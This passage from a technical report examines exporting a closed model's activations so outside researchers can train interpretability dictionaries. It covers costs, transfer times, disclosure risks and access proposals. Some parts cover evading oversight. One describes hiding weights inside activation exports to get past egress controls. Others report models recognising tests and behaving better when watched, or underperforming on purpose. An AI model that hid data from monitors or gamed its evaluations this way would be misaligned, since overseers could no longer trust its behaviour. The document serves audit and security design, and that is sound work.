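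|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site, 160 million tokens | 2.3 TB | 5 hours | 31 minutes | 3 minutes |
| One site, 3 billion tokens, 4-bit | 11 TB | 1 day | 2.4 hours | 14 minutes |
| One site, 3 billion tokens, Goodfire's files | 33 TB | 3 days | 7 hours | 44 minutes |
| Residual stream at four layers | 172 TB | 16 days | 1.6 days | 4 hours |
| All MLP inputs and outputs, 4-bit | 1.3 PB | 4 months | 12 days | 1.2 days |
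| All MLP inputs and outputs, 16-bit | 5.2 PB | 16 months | 49 days | 5 days |
| For comparison: all of Gemma Scope 2 | 110 PB | 28 years | 2.8 years | 102 days |

These times are for a transfer that uses the line's full capacity, which is rare on a university's shared connection. At half speed they double. Distance can also slow a transfer, because the sender on a single connection may have to wait for confirmation from the other end before sending more. Software for large transfers therefore usually opens many connections at once.

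An evaluator may also have a deadline. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only a week. Goodfire's 33 TB would arrive within a week at 1 Gbit/s, but the 5.2 PB for a CLT would take more than 20 business days even at 10 Gbit/s. Sending the files in batches lets the researcher start training on the first 160 million activations after half an hour.

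### Prices and physical disks

Cloud companies charge for sending data out. In October 2026, AWS's list price for transfers to the internet was \$0.09 per GB for the first 10 TB in a month, \$0.085 for the next 40 TB, \$0.07 for the next 100 TB and \$0.05 for the next 350 TB. AWS asks customers who send more than 500 TB in a month to contact it. A connection running continuously at under 2 Gbit/s can send that much. Standard storage on AWS costs \$0.023 per GB per month, according to Filebase's *AWS S3 Pricing in 2026*.

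| Export | Size | Sending it once | Storing it for a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site, 160 million tokens | 2.3 TB | \$180 | \$50 |
| One site, 3 billion tokens, Goodfire's files | 33 TB | \$2,700 | \$710 |
| Residual stream at four layers | 172 TB | \$11,900 | \$3,700 |
| All MLP inputs and outputs | 5.2 PB | \$250,000 | \$110,000 |

The last row assumes that AWS extends its lowest listed transfer price beyond 500 TB. A customer transferring that much data would probably negotiate a discount.

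At these prices, sending activations costs more than computing them. By the earlier estimate, recording activations for 3 billion tokens costs about \$1,200 in GPU time, less than half the cost of sending the 33 TB. For all MLP inputs and outputs, the GPUs would cost about \$5,800 even if slow disks stretched the recording to 29 hours, and sending the files would cost over 40 times as much.

A researcher can avoid most of the charge by renting machines from the same cloud company. Copying between two AWS regions costs about \$0.02 per GB, or roughly \$600 for 33 TB, and reading stored files from machines in the same region is usually free. AWS also waives transfer fees for qualified researchers, up to 15% of their total monthly spending, so a researcher would need a bill of about \$18,000 that month to have the whole \$2,700 waived. The waiver probably wouldn't help if the files left from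 the provider's account, because the provider would be paying.

The largest exports can be shipped on physical disks instead. Suppose a drive holds 30 TB and reads or writes 250 MB per second, and delivery takes two days (all illustrative). Goodfire's recording fits on two drives, and copying it at both ends and delivering it takes about three and a half days, which is slower than a 1 Gbit/s line. The 5.2 PB fills 175 drives, but takes under five days if the provider fills them all at once and the researcher reads them all at once. That is about as fast as a 100 Gbit/s line, which few researchers have, but both sides need hardware that can move 44 GB per second. Parcels can get lost, so the provider should also encrypt the drives and send the key separately.

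### Streaming to a remote trainer

When a provider streams activations, the line has to keep up with the model. Ten of Goodfire's nodes process 140,000 tokens per second, so recording one site produces

$$140{,}000 \times 14{,}336 \times 8 \approx 1.6 \times 10^{10}\ \text{bits per second} = 16\ \text{Gbit/s}$$

for six hours.

| What ten nodes record | 16-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 16 Gbit/s | 4 Gbit/s |
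| One transcoder's input and output | 32 Gbit/s | 8 Gbit/s |
| Residual stream at four layers | 64 Gbit/s | 16 Gbit/s |
| All MLP inputs and outputs | 1,960 Gbit/s | 490 Gbit/s |

Streaming one or two sites is therefore realistic for a well-connected institution, but streaming to a CLT at this speed is unrealistic even with 4-bit rounding.

If the line carries only 10 Gbit/s, a 16 Gbit/s stream builds up a backlog of about 0.76 GB per second, which fills a terabyte of memory in 22 minutes. After that the model can run only as fast as the line allows, and the job takes 9.6 hours instead of six. All 80 GPUs stay reserved, so the job uses about 765 GPU-hours instead of 480. Running six nodes from the start takes 9.9 hours and avoids the extra GPU-hours. The provider could also let the backlog spill onto the nodes' own disks. The backlog would peak at about 16 TB, and the line would need another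 three and a half hours to clear it after the GPUs had finished.

The researcher's trainer can also be the bottleneck. By the earlier estimates, keeping up with ten nodes takes four GPUs for a dictionary with 128,000 latents and 25 for one with a million. With only eight GPUs, the six-hour job would take 18 hours for the larger dictionary, and three of Goodfire's nodes could supply almost everything the trainer could use. The two sides should measure the trainer's speed before the provider reserves any machines.

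When either part falls behind for long, the provider can drop a random share of tokens at the source, which keeps the mix of text the same. The share of information lost is smaller than the share of tokens dropped, because activations from the same document are partly redundant. The model still has to process every token, so the provider saves bandwidth but no GPU time.

The connection can also fail completely. A one-hour outage at 16 Gbit/s leaves 7.2 TB of activations unsent. If the provider's software numbers each block of data and keeps it until the researcher's machine confirms it has arrived, the stream can resume without gaps or duplicates.

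For security purposes, a stream of activations that leaves the provider is an export. The provider can ask the researcher to discard each activation after use, but can't easily check that this happens. A researcher who wants to train on the activations more than once also has a good reason to save some.

### What the files disclose

Anyone can find the model's width by counting the values in any activation. A recording from every layer also reveals the depth. Companies mostly keep these figures secret for closed models, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that outsiders can sometimes work out the width from the output probabilities a model returns.

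Sending activations can also reveal the text that produced them. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different activations in typical language models, and shows that the exact prompt can be recovered from a layer's activations. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) studied recovery from the last layer of GPT-2 and concluded that its activations are "as sensitive as the original text".

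Both methods involve running the model, and an outsider can't run a closed model without its weights. That gives some protection, but a provider shouldn't rely on it, because the weights might leak later and the files would still exist. Rounding the activations probably doesn't help much, because one Kimi activation still holds 28,672 bits at 4 bits per number, and 18 bits are enough to tell apart 262,144 tokens.

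This matters only for private text, not for text that is public or came from the researcher, who needs the token labels anyway to interpret the latents. If a provider records its users' conversations, deleting the token labels does not make the files anonymous. A recording from a chat product could also expose hidden instructions that the provider places before each conversation. The simplest precaution is to export activations only for text that the provider would be willing to share directly.

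The most commercially sensitive information that activations disclose is how the model computes. The input-output pairs used to train a transcoder could help a competitor imitate the MLP block, and the researcher's trained transcoder would itself be an approximate copy of that block. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, go further, saying that someone with "comprehensive access to activations" can approximately infer a model's weights "without significant difficulty". They cite no experiment, and this is a strong claim to apply to a trillion-parameter model.

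Providers might still worry about how much data the activations contain. Kimi K2 Thinking has around 17 billion parameters per layer, mostly in the experts. The MLP outputs of one layer for 3 billion tokens contain 21.5 trillion numbers, or over 1,000 for each parameter. Each token uses only a few experts, but if K2 Thinking chooses 8 of 384 as K2.6 does, the average expert still processes about 60 million tokens. A shortage of data therefore probably wouldn't stop an imitator. Recovering the weights might still be impossible, since many of the numbers are redundant and fitting a network to them may fail.

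The risk depends on which activations are in the files. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that sharing a small subset of a model's weights is unlikely to be dangerous, while some internal values that are not weights may allow someone to reconstruct the weights. By the same reasoning, the residual stream at one site should reveal less about individual blocks than the inputs and outputs of all 61. But together with the text, it still shows what all the earlier layers jointly compute, which a competitor could use as a training target for a smaller model.

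For an open model such as Kimi K2 Thinking, private text is the only one of these secrecy concerns that still applies. But it is also easier to send the weights of such a model than its activations.

### Limits on outbound traffic

A trillion parameters take up 2 TB at 16 bits each and 0.5 TB at 4 bits. Goodfire's 33 TB of activations is 16 to 66 times as large as the model that produced it, and the 5.2 PB for a CLT is at least 2,600 times as large. Even 160 million activations from one site take up slightly more space than the 16-bit weights.

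This comparison matters because providers now rely partly on the size of the weights to protect them. In May 2025, Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 protections, a stricter set of safeguards introduced with Claude Opus 4. They include egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave the secure environments where the weights are. Anthropic described the controls as preliminary, but it expects the limits to eventually become low enough that stealing the weights unnoticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise broken into its systems. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic adds that security systems can block the traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft.

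An export would run straight into such a limit. The model has to run where its weights are, so the activations start out in the same environment. If a cap lets the weights out in no less than $t_{\text{weights}}$, an export under the same cap takes

$$t_{\text{export}} = t_{\text{weights}} \times \frac{\text{size of export}}{\text{size of weights}}$$

Anthropic doesn't give its limits. If a provider wants a theft of 2 TB of weights to take at least 30 days, so that it has time to notice, the cap is about 6 Mbit/s, which is slower than many home connections.

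| Export | Size relative to 16-bit weights | Time under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| One site, 160 million tokens | 1.1 | 34 days |
| One site, 3 billion tokens, Goodfire's files | 16.5 | 16 months |
| Residual stream at four layers | 86 | 7 years |
| All MLP inputs and outputs | 2,600 | 215 years |

A researcher could therefore get a bulk export only through an exception to the cap. In its report, Anthropic lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its next steps and says it may eventually have to move its weights to networks with no outside connection. The trend is against exports, even though the report's security standard is meant to protect weights, not activations.

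With an exception to the network cap, someone could also hide the model's weights among the activations. The weights would make up less than 5% of a 43 TB transfer, and encrypted weights look much like encrypted activations to anyone monitoring the line. Shipping disks would avoid the cap, but the weights could be hidden on the disks too.

The provider can make an exception narrower. It knows in advance how many bytes the export should contain, at least if the files are uncompressed, so it can refuse anything larger. It can also copy the files to a separate machine that has no access to the weights, have a second employee inspect them there, and allow the transfer only from that machine. The inspector could recompute the activations for a random sample of blocks and compare them with the files. If 2 TB of a 43 TB export were something else, a sample of 100 blocks would miss it less than 1%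 of the time. This comparison would catch only crude substitutions, and all of these measures take up security staff time that the provider would rather use for other work.

Smaller exports are easier to justify. At 4 bits per value, 160 million activations from one site take up about 0.6 TB, which is small enough for a short, supervised transfer. A security team would be very unlikely to accept an exception for a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on a closed model.

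### Proposals for outside access, and the objections

People who argue for deeper access mostly want outsiders to be able to check providers' safety claims. Casper and colleagues argue that tests on a model's outputs can reveal failures but can't rule them out, because nobody can try every input. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor could test for it by comparing the model's answers to liberal and conservative users. But if a classifier could not predict a user's politics from the model's activations, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers to them. They also mention SAEs as a way to study a model's internals more thoroughly.

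Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy post written with the auditing institute AVERI, adds a more recent reason. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave better as a result, often without mentioning the test in their reasoning. In its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic found written signs of this awareness 0.8% of the time and unwritten signs, visible only in the activations, 6.5% of the time. Apollo Research wants evaluators to get activations by default when they have reason to suspect that a model recognises tests or deliberately underperforms on them. It also wants outside evaluators to have access equivalent to what the company's own evaluators used.

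This is a good argument for access to activations, but a weaker one for exporting them. Running a probe over 1,000 transcripts of 20,000 tokens each involves 20 million activations, or 287 GB at one site for a model as wide as Kimi. Only the probe's scores, about 40 MB, have to leave the provider. Casper's sycophancy test could work the same way. Training a dictionary takes far more activations than either, but they have to leave only if the researcher trains it outside the provider.

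Bucknall and Trager made the most concrete early proposal. They reviewed 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what model access such work requires. Interpretability research needed the most access. Of the 25 interpretability papers, 14 studied models from the researchers' own organisations, nine studied open models, and none relied solely on a company's API. One interviewee said that at the current level of understanding, "you'd need everything".

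Even so, the research API that Bucknall and Trager recommend leaves out activations. It would offer output probabilities, fine-tuning, information about the model, families of related models, and continued access to old versions after new ones come out. They omitted activations because activations are sensitive and because the methods that use them were immature. The first reason still holds, but the second has weakened since 2023 because researchers have now trained dictionaries on models the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Bucknall and Trager also noted that a researcher can train a probe on activations without seeing them. The same idea extends naturally to dictionaries.

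*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives the fullest list of objections. The report, from the British defence think tank RUSI, draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts to rate the risks of each kind of access to a closed model. It rates read access to a model's internals as high risk for model theft and accidental exposure, and medium risk for helping someone reconstruct the model's capabilities. But it puts activations in the same category as weights, and the theft it describes is of weights and architecture, so the high rating is weak evidence about the risk of sharing activations alone. The report calls its ratings indicative and acknowledges that some of the threats are hypothetical.

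Two of their recommended safeguards would rule out a bulk export: an environment from which evaluators can't export anything, and a contract with a "strict prohibition on 'distillation-style' data logging". Distillation means training one model to imitate another from its recorded outputs, and training a transcoder on recorded MLP outputs is very close to that. A researcher negotiating an export would need the contract to explicitly allow training dictionaries.

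*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* is more optimistic, concluding that although activations make reverse-engineering easier, safeguards can probably keep the risk manageable. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) class SAEs as a technique that works with information from a single layer, and transcoders as one that needs more comprehensive access. The files exported for transcoders also disclose more, so a provider could reasonably agree to an SAE export and refuse one for transcoders.

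None of these proposals seems to address how much data a dictionary needs. They cover what an evaluator may see or do, so a provider could agree to let an evaluator read activations while expecting to release a few gigabytes. Their safeguards mostly assume that the sensitive material stays on the provider's servers. Casper and colleagues favour interfaces that let auditors run their own analyses while the weights stay there, and Apollo Research suggests isolated environments for sensitive evaluations. Anthropic's traffic limits do address volume, but they are meant to prevent theft and make no provision for research.

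Another objection to any export, whatever its size, is that the provider can't take the files back, whereas it can end an evaluator's access to an interface at any time. Hurel and colleagues recall that Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in 2023, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. A contract can require the researcher to delete the files by a certain date, but the provider would mostly have to trust the researcher to do it.

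## Training the dictionary at the provider

A provider that trains the dictionary on its own machines avoids most of these problems, because the activations stay where the model runs and only the finished dictionary has to leave. For a million latents on a model as wide as Kimi K2 Thinking, the transfer is 30 GB instead of 43 TB. But the researcher has to specify nearly everything in writing before training starts, then rely on the provider to implement it correctly.

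### The job specification

*Size Doesn't Matter* gives the complete training recipe for its Qwen3-8B dictionaries in about ten lines, including the random seed. The example below adapts that recipe to a closed model with Kimi K2 Thinking's dimensions.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and number format |
| Text | 3 billion tokens from a fixed list of documents, half web pages and half agent transcripts, without start markers or padding |
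| Site | Residual stream after the MLP block of layer 31, counting from 0, before RMSNorm |
| Dictionary | BatchTopK SAE with 1,048,576 latents |
| Sparsity | 80 active latents per token on average |
| Budget | 3 billion unique activations, each presented once |
| Optimizer | Adam; batches of 2,048; learning rate 0.00005, with 1,000 warm-up steps and a linear decay over the last 20% of training |
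| Dead latents | Extra loss term with weight 1/32; a latent counts as dead after 10 million tokens without activity |
| Seeds | Two, with the same data order |
| Evaluations | Explained variance, dead latents and spliced loss on held-out text |
| Deliverables | Weights, training logs, top passages for each latent, latent activations on chosen text, a sample of held-out activations |

The optimizer settings come from dictionaries with 65,536 latents. A small pilot should test at least the learning rate before the provider trains a dictionary 16 times as large.

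BatchTopK suits a remote job because the researcher sets the number of active latents directly. With an ordinary sparsity penalty, the provider has to find the right weight $\lambda$ by trial and error, and each trial could require another request. McDougall and colleagues trained their JumpReLU dictionaries with a penalty on the squared distance between the number of active latents and a target, so a request for this design should name the target. With BatchTopK, which latents are active for a token depends on the rest of the batch, so the provider should also supply a fixed threshold for use on single passages.

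If the site, the text or the model version is wrong, someone has to run the job again. For example, the Qwen team trained the *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries only on the residual stream, using the chat version of Qwen3.5-27B and the base versions of the other six models. Anyone who wants to compare the base and chat versions of the 27B model, or to trace circuits with transcoders, needs new dictionaries. They can train these themselves because Qwen's models are open, but with a closed model they would have to go back to the provider.

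Other omissions leave a good dictionary that gives wrong answers. Many training libraries subtract the decoder's bias from the activation before encoding it. With $\sigma$ for the sparsity rule:

$$f(x) = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big) = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + (b_{\text{enc}} - W_{\text{enc}}\,b_{\text{dec}})\big)$$

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compares public SAEs and runs each one with the arithmetic of the library that trained it, including this subtraction. McDougall and colleagues also trained with the subtraction, but merged it into the encoder's bias before release, as on the right-hand side. A researcher who receives merged weights and subtracts $b_{\text{dec}}$ again shifts the input to every latent. For example, if a latent's input should be 5 − 3 = 2, subtracting the 3 again gives −1, and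 the latent looks inactive.

Rescaling the activations for training causes similar trouble. McDougall and colleagues adjusted the trained weights so that users don't have to rescale anything. If a provider skips this adjustment and doesn't send the scaling factor, the dictionary gets inputs at the wrong scale. Researchers can easily catch both mistakes if the provider includes a few activations with their correct latent values, which they can compare with their own code's output.

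The provider should also document the token budget. One EleutherAI release in the comparison of public SAEs doesn't give one, so someone who finds no latent for a rare concept in that dictionary can't estimate how likely the training text was to contain the concept. For another release, multiplying 120,000 steps by 16,384 activations per step gives 1.97 billion, close to the stated 2 billion. This total counts an activation each time it is used in training, so the provider should also report the number of unique activations.

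Finally, both sides need to agree on what counts as a good result. McDougall and colleagues note that there is no consensus on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality, so the specification should include the formula for each metric and a minimum score. Besides the usual metrics, it would be useful to include the number of latents active on more than 10% of tokens. McDougall and colleagues eliminated such latents with an extra penalty, and found that latents that activate less often tend to be easier to interpret.

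### Size and computation

An SAE's encoder and decoder each have $M \times d$ weights, so the example has

$$2 \times 1{,}048{,}576 \times 7{,}168 \approx 15.0\ \text{billion}$$

At 16 bits each, the trained weights occupy 30 GB, roughly 1,400 times less than the 43 TB of activations used for training. Sending the weights over a 1 Gbit/s line takes four minutes. Under the illustrative 6 Mbit/s cap on outbound traffic, it would take 11 hours, compared with 21 months for the activations.

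Training takes about six operations per weight for each presentation:

$$6 \times (15.0 \times 10^9) \times (3 \times 10^9) \approx 2.7 \times 10^{20}$$

That is about 150 GPU-hours at half of a modern GPU's maximum speed. Generating the activations adds 480 GPU-hours at Goodfire's pace. At the earlier illustrative price of \$2.50 per GPU-hour, both steps together cost about \$1,600, less than the \$2,700 list price for sending Goodfire's compressed files over the internet once.

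The table compares this SAE with other dictionaries for the same model, each trained on 3 billion tokens.

| Dictionary | Parameters | Size at 16 bits | Training data | Training operations | GPU-hours for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, 128,000 latents | 1.8 billion | 3.7 GB | 43 TB | 3.3 × 10^19 | 18 |
| SAE, 1 million latents | 15 billion | 30 GB | 43 TB | 2.7 × 10^20 | 150 |
| Transcoder, 1 million latents | 15 billion | 30 GB | 86 TB | 2.7 × 10^20 | 150 |
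| CLT, 65,536 latents per layer | 917 billion | 1.8 TB | 5.2 PB | 1.7 × 10^22 | 9,200 |

The CLT is so large because each latent has a separate decoder column for its own layer and every later one. At 16 bits, it is almost as large as Kimi, so a traffic cap designed to keep the model's weights from leaving would also keep the CLT from leaving. Just storing its weights, gradients and optimizer state in 32-bit numbers would take at least 184 GPUs with 80 GB each.

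The 9,200 GPU-hour figure is for dense training, which computes with every latent. Skipping inactive latents, as McDougall and colleagues did, takes far less computation but leaves the finished file the same size. Covering fewer layers shrinks the file. A CLT over 16 of the 61 layers would have 71 billion parameters and take up 143 GB.

### What only the running model can provide

Spliced loss measures how much a dictionary's errors matter to the model. The model processes held-out text up to the chosen site, the software replaces each activation $x$ with the dictionary's reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and the model finishes its prediction. The result is the rise in prediction error:

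$$\Delta L = L(\text{model with } \hat{x}) - L(\text{model with } x)$$

McDougall and colleagues measured this on 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens, or 2.1 million tokens. At Goodfire's speed, one Kimi node processes that much text in two and a half minutes, so testing a dozen dictionaries takes about half an hour. The provider needs software that can write activations back into the model as well as copy them out.

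A researcher who has exported activations from a closed model can't run this test alone. They could send the provider their dictionary, or the 2.1 million reconstructions, and ask for the spliced loss. Either upload is 30 GB in this example.

End-to-end fine-tuning goes further and trains the dictionary on its effect on the model's predictions. McDougall and colleagues applied it to a few selected dictionaries after ordinary training, with the objective

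$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\,\beta\,\text{KL}\big(p(x),\,p(\hat{x})\big)}{1 + \beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL} + 10^{-8}}$$

MSE is the reconstruction error. $p(x)$ and $p(\hat{x})$ are the model's next-token probabilities with the original activation and with the reconstruction, and the KL divergence measures how much they differ. The researcher chooses $\beta$, the weight on predictions relative to reconstruction. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives ordinary training. The factor $\alpha$ puts the two terms on the same scale, and training treats it as a constant when computing gradients.

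This scaling makes the loss curve uninformative. For $\beta = 1$, the loss equals the MSE for practically any values, even while the gradients push the KL divergence down. For example, an MSE of 0.2 and a KL divergence of 0.05 give $\alpha = 4$ and a loss of (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. A specification that includes this phase should therefore require a separate log of the KL divergence.

The gradients must pass back through every layer after the site. For a site halfway through the model, each token takes about as much computation as two forward passes: a full pass to get $p(x)$, half a pass to get $p(\hat{x})$, and another half to carry the gradients back. Inference servers generally don't compute gradients, so the provider has to load the model into training software. An outside trainer would have to send reconstructions to the provider and receive gradients back at every step, about 29 MB each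 way for a batch of 2,048.

### What the provider hands over

Dictionary weights are of little use on new text without the model's activations on that text, because the encoder takes activations as input. With the weights alone, a researcher can compare latents' directions between seeds or dictionary sizes and compute the input-independent part of the connections between transcoder latents, but can't find out what a latent responds to.

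After training the dictionary, the provider can share its latent activations on chosen text. With 80 active latents per token, each stored as a 4-byte index and a 2-byte value, a token takes 480 bytes, about one-thirtieth the size of the original activation. Ten million tokens take 4.8 GB. But anyone who also has the decoder can reconstruct approximate activations, since $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$. A security team should therefore treat the latent activations and decoder together as a compressed export of activations.

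| Deliverable | Data that leaves | What the researcher can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary weights | 30 GB | Compare latents' directions | No use on new text |
| Latent activations on 10 million tokens | 4.8 GB | Interpret latents and count how often they occur | Covers only that text |
| Viewer | Only what appears on screen | Look up a latent's top passages | The provider chooses what to display |
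| Scoring service | 480 bytes per token | Apply the dictionary to new text | Lasts only as long as the provider runs it |

The most useful of these for a closed model is probably a scoring service, which returns the active latents for any text the researcher submits. It also lets the provider withhold the decoder. The service would have to accept interventions too if it were to support causal experiments, such as suppressing a latent to see whether the model's rhyme changes.

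### Objections and checks

Slow iteration is the most practical objection. A researcher with the activation files can try another dictionary size the same afternoon. If every job takes a week to approve and run, a six-week project allows only six attempts. Ordering a range of dictionaries at the start helps. At their four main layers, McDougall and colleagues trained residual-stream SAEs in four sizes, from about 16,000 to a million latents, each with 10, 50 and 150 active latents per token. For one Kimi site, all twelve dictionaries could share a single run of the language model. The job would take about 1,080 GPU-hours, only 70% more than a job for a single million-latent dictionary. The researcher can also debug the training code on an open model before giving it to the provider.

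Errors that the researcher can't see are a more serious problem. A small export of held-out activations can catch many of them. Ten thousand activations, each from a different document, take up 143 MB. If the standard deviation of the reconstruction error across tokens is about equal to its mean, the researcher can estimate the unexplained share of variance with a standard error of about 1% of its value and compare it with the provider's figure. A million activations take up 14 GB and let the researcher check rarer latents too, since a latent that is active on 1 in 100,000 tokens should appear about ten times.

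The researcher should choose the text for this test and keep it private until training ends. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that evaluators have secrets to protect too, including held-out test sets. A provider that receives the test documents early could train on them, even by accident. To rule this out, the provider can send a checksum of the finished weights before it sees the text.

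Using a fixed random seed helps separate mistakes from chance, because changing the seed alone changes many latents. The provider could train twice on the first 1% of the data and compare the results. Both runs must use the same saved activations, about 430 GB, because recomputing them introduces small differences that training can amplify. A broader test is to run the same code on an open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, where the researcher can repeat the whole job.

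These checks are better at finding honest mistakes than deception. If a provider trained the dictionary on a different model and took the held-out activations from that model too, all the figures would agree. Someone working on site, with access to the code and logs, would have a better chance of noticing the substitution.

Technical checks also can't stop a provider from limiting what the researcher publishes. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, assessed Anthropic, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the redacted evidence.

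A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), quotes Anthropic as saying that it can't veto METR's publications but can require redactions in set categories, including model architecture. A dictionary could fall under such rules even if the findings are harmless, because the shape of its weight matrices reveals the model's width.

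OpenAI's terms could be stricter for unreleased models. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) treat work created with such models as confidential and require written approval before publication. A contract for a dictionary job should therefore state whether the researcher may publish the weights, the latents' descriptions and the test results. It should also allow the researcher to disclose what the provider withheld.

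### Precedents

The clearest precedents for provider-trained dictionaries are the two Gemma Scope suites and *Qwen-Scope*, for which the companies trained dictionaries on their own models and released the dictionary weights. McDougall and colleagues published theirs under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. But the models are also open, so users can generate activations for new text and check the results. The companies also chose the sites, sizes and sparsity levels themselves rather than following an outsider's specification.

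Remote execution gives outside researchers more control. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) describes the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service funded by the US National Science Foundation. Researchers write code that runs between a model's steps on the service's machines, so they can read and change activations and compute gradients without having the model's weights. In principle, they could also train a dictionary there and download only the dictionary's finished weights.

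The service's initial mission was to host large open models such as Llama 3 405B, and the memo presents closed models as a later stage. For closed models, Bau proposed limiting outbound bandwidth so tightly that stealing the weights would take many months, even with all users' bandwidth combined. Researchers would do their analysis on the service and download very little, which suits a million-latent SAE much better than a bulk export of activations.

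Tinker, a remote training service from Thinking Machines Lab, also lets users write the training loop, which the company runs on its GPUs. When it launched in 2025, the service was for fine-tuning open language models, not for training dictionaries on their activations.

For closed models, the nearest precedents are on-site placements. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that these placements allow deeper assessments under stronger security controls. In October 2026, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR (*An update on independent evaluators*). The team is there to assess risk, and the announcement describes METR publishing its own findings. A team with that much access might be able to inspect a dictionary training job, but training a dictionary is not its stated task.

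A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Goodfire's placement is the most relevant. According to OpenAI passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Goodfire's researchers will use their own platform to analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire has the experience to train a dictionary at OpenAI, but OpenAI's description doesn't mention one.

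The other placements show how narrow the terms can be. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models. Transluce, a nonprofit, can use some of its own tools, and OpenAI pays for the computing. But OpenAI decides on requests for more access, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-level access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month placement of six people, also under scoped rules.

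Critics told NPR that the programme falls short of the access Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, had promised in September (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

No provider of a closed model appears to offer dictionary training to an outsider's specification. OpenAI's 2025 list of what it gives outside testers included early model versions, written reasoning and models with fewer safeguards, but not activations or training jobs. The 2026 placements give deeper access but don't add such a service. The obstacle is probably not technical, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both trained large SAEs on their own closed models.

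Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the same access as in-house ones, which would help outsiders ask for a dictionary. Apollo Research notes that the EU's code of practice already counts activations and gradients, where appropriate, as part of adequate access for in-house evaluators. Under equal access, a company that uses a dictionary in its own safety tests would have to let outside evaluators use an equivalent one, or show that they don't need it.
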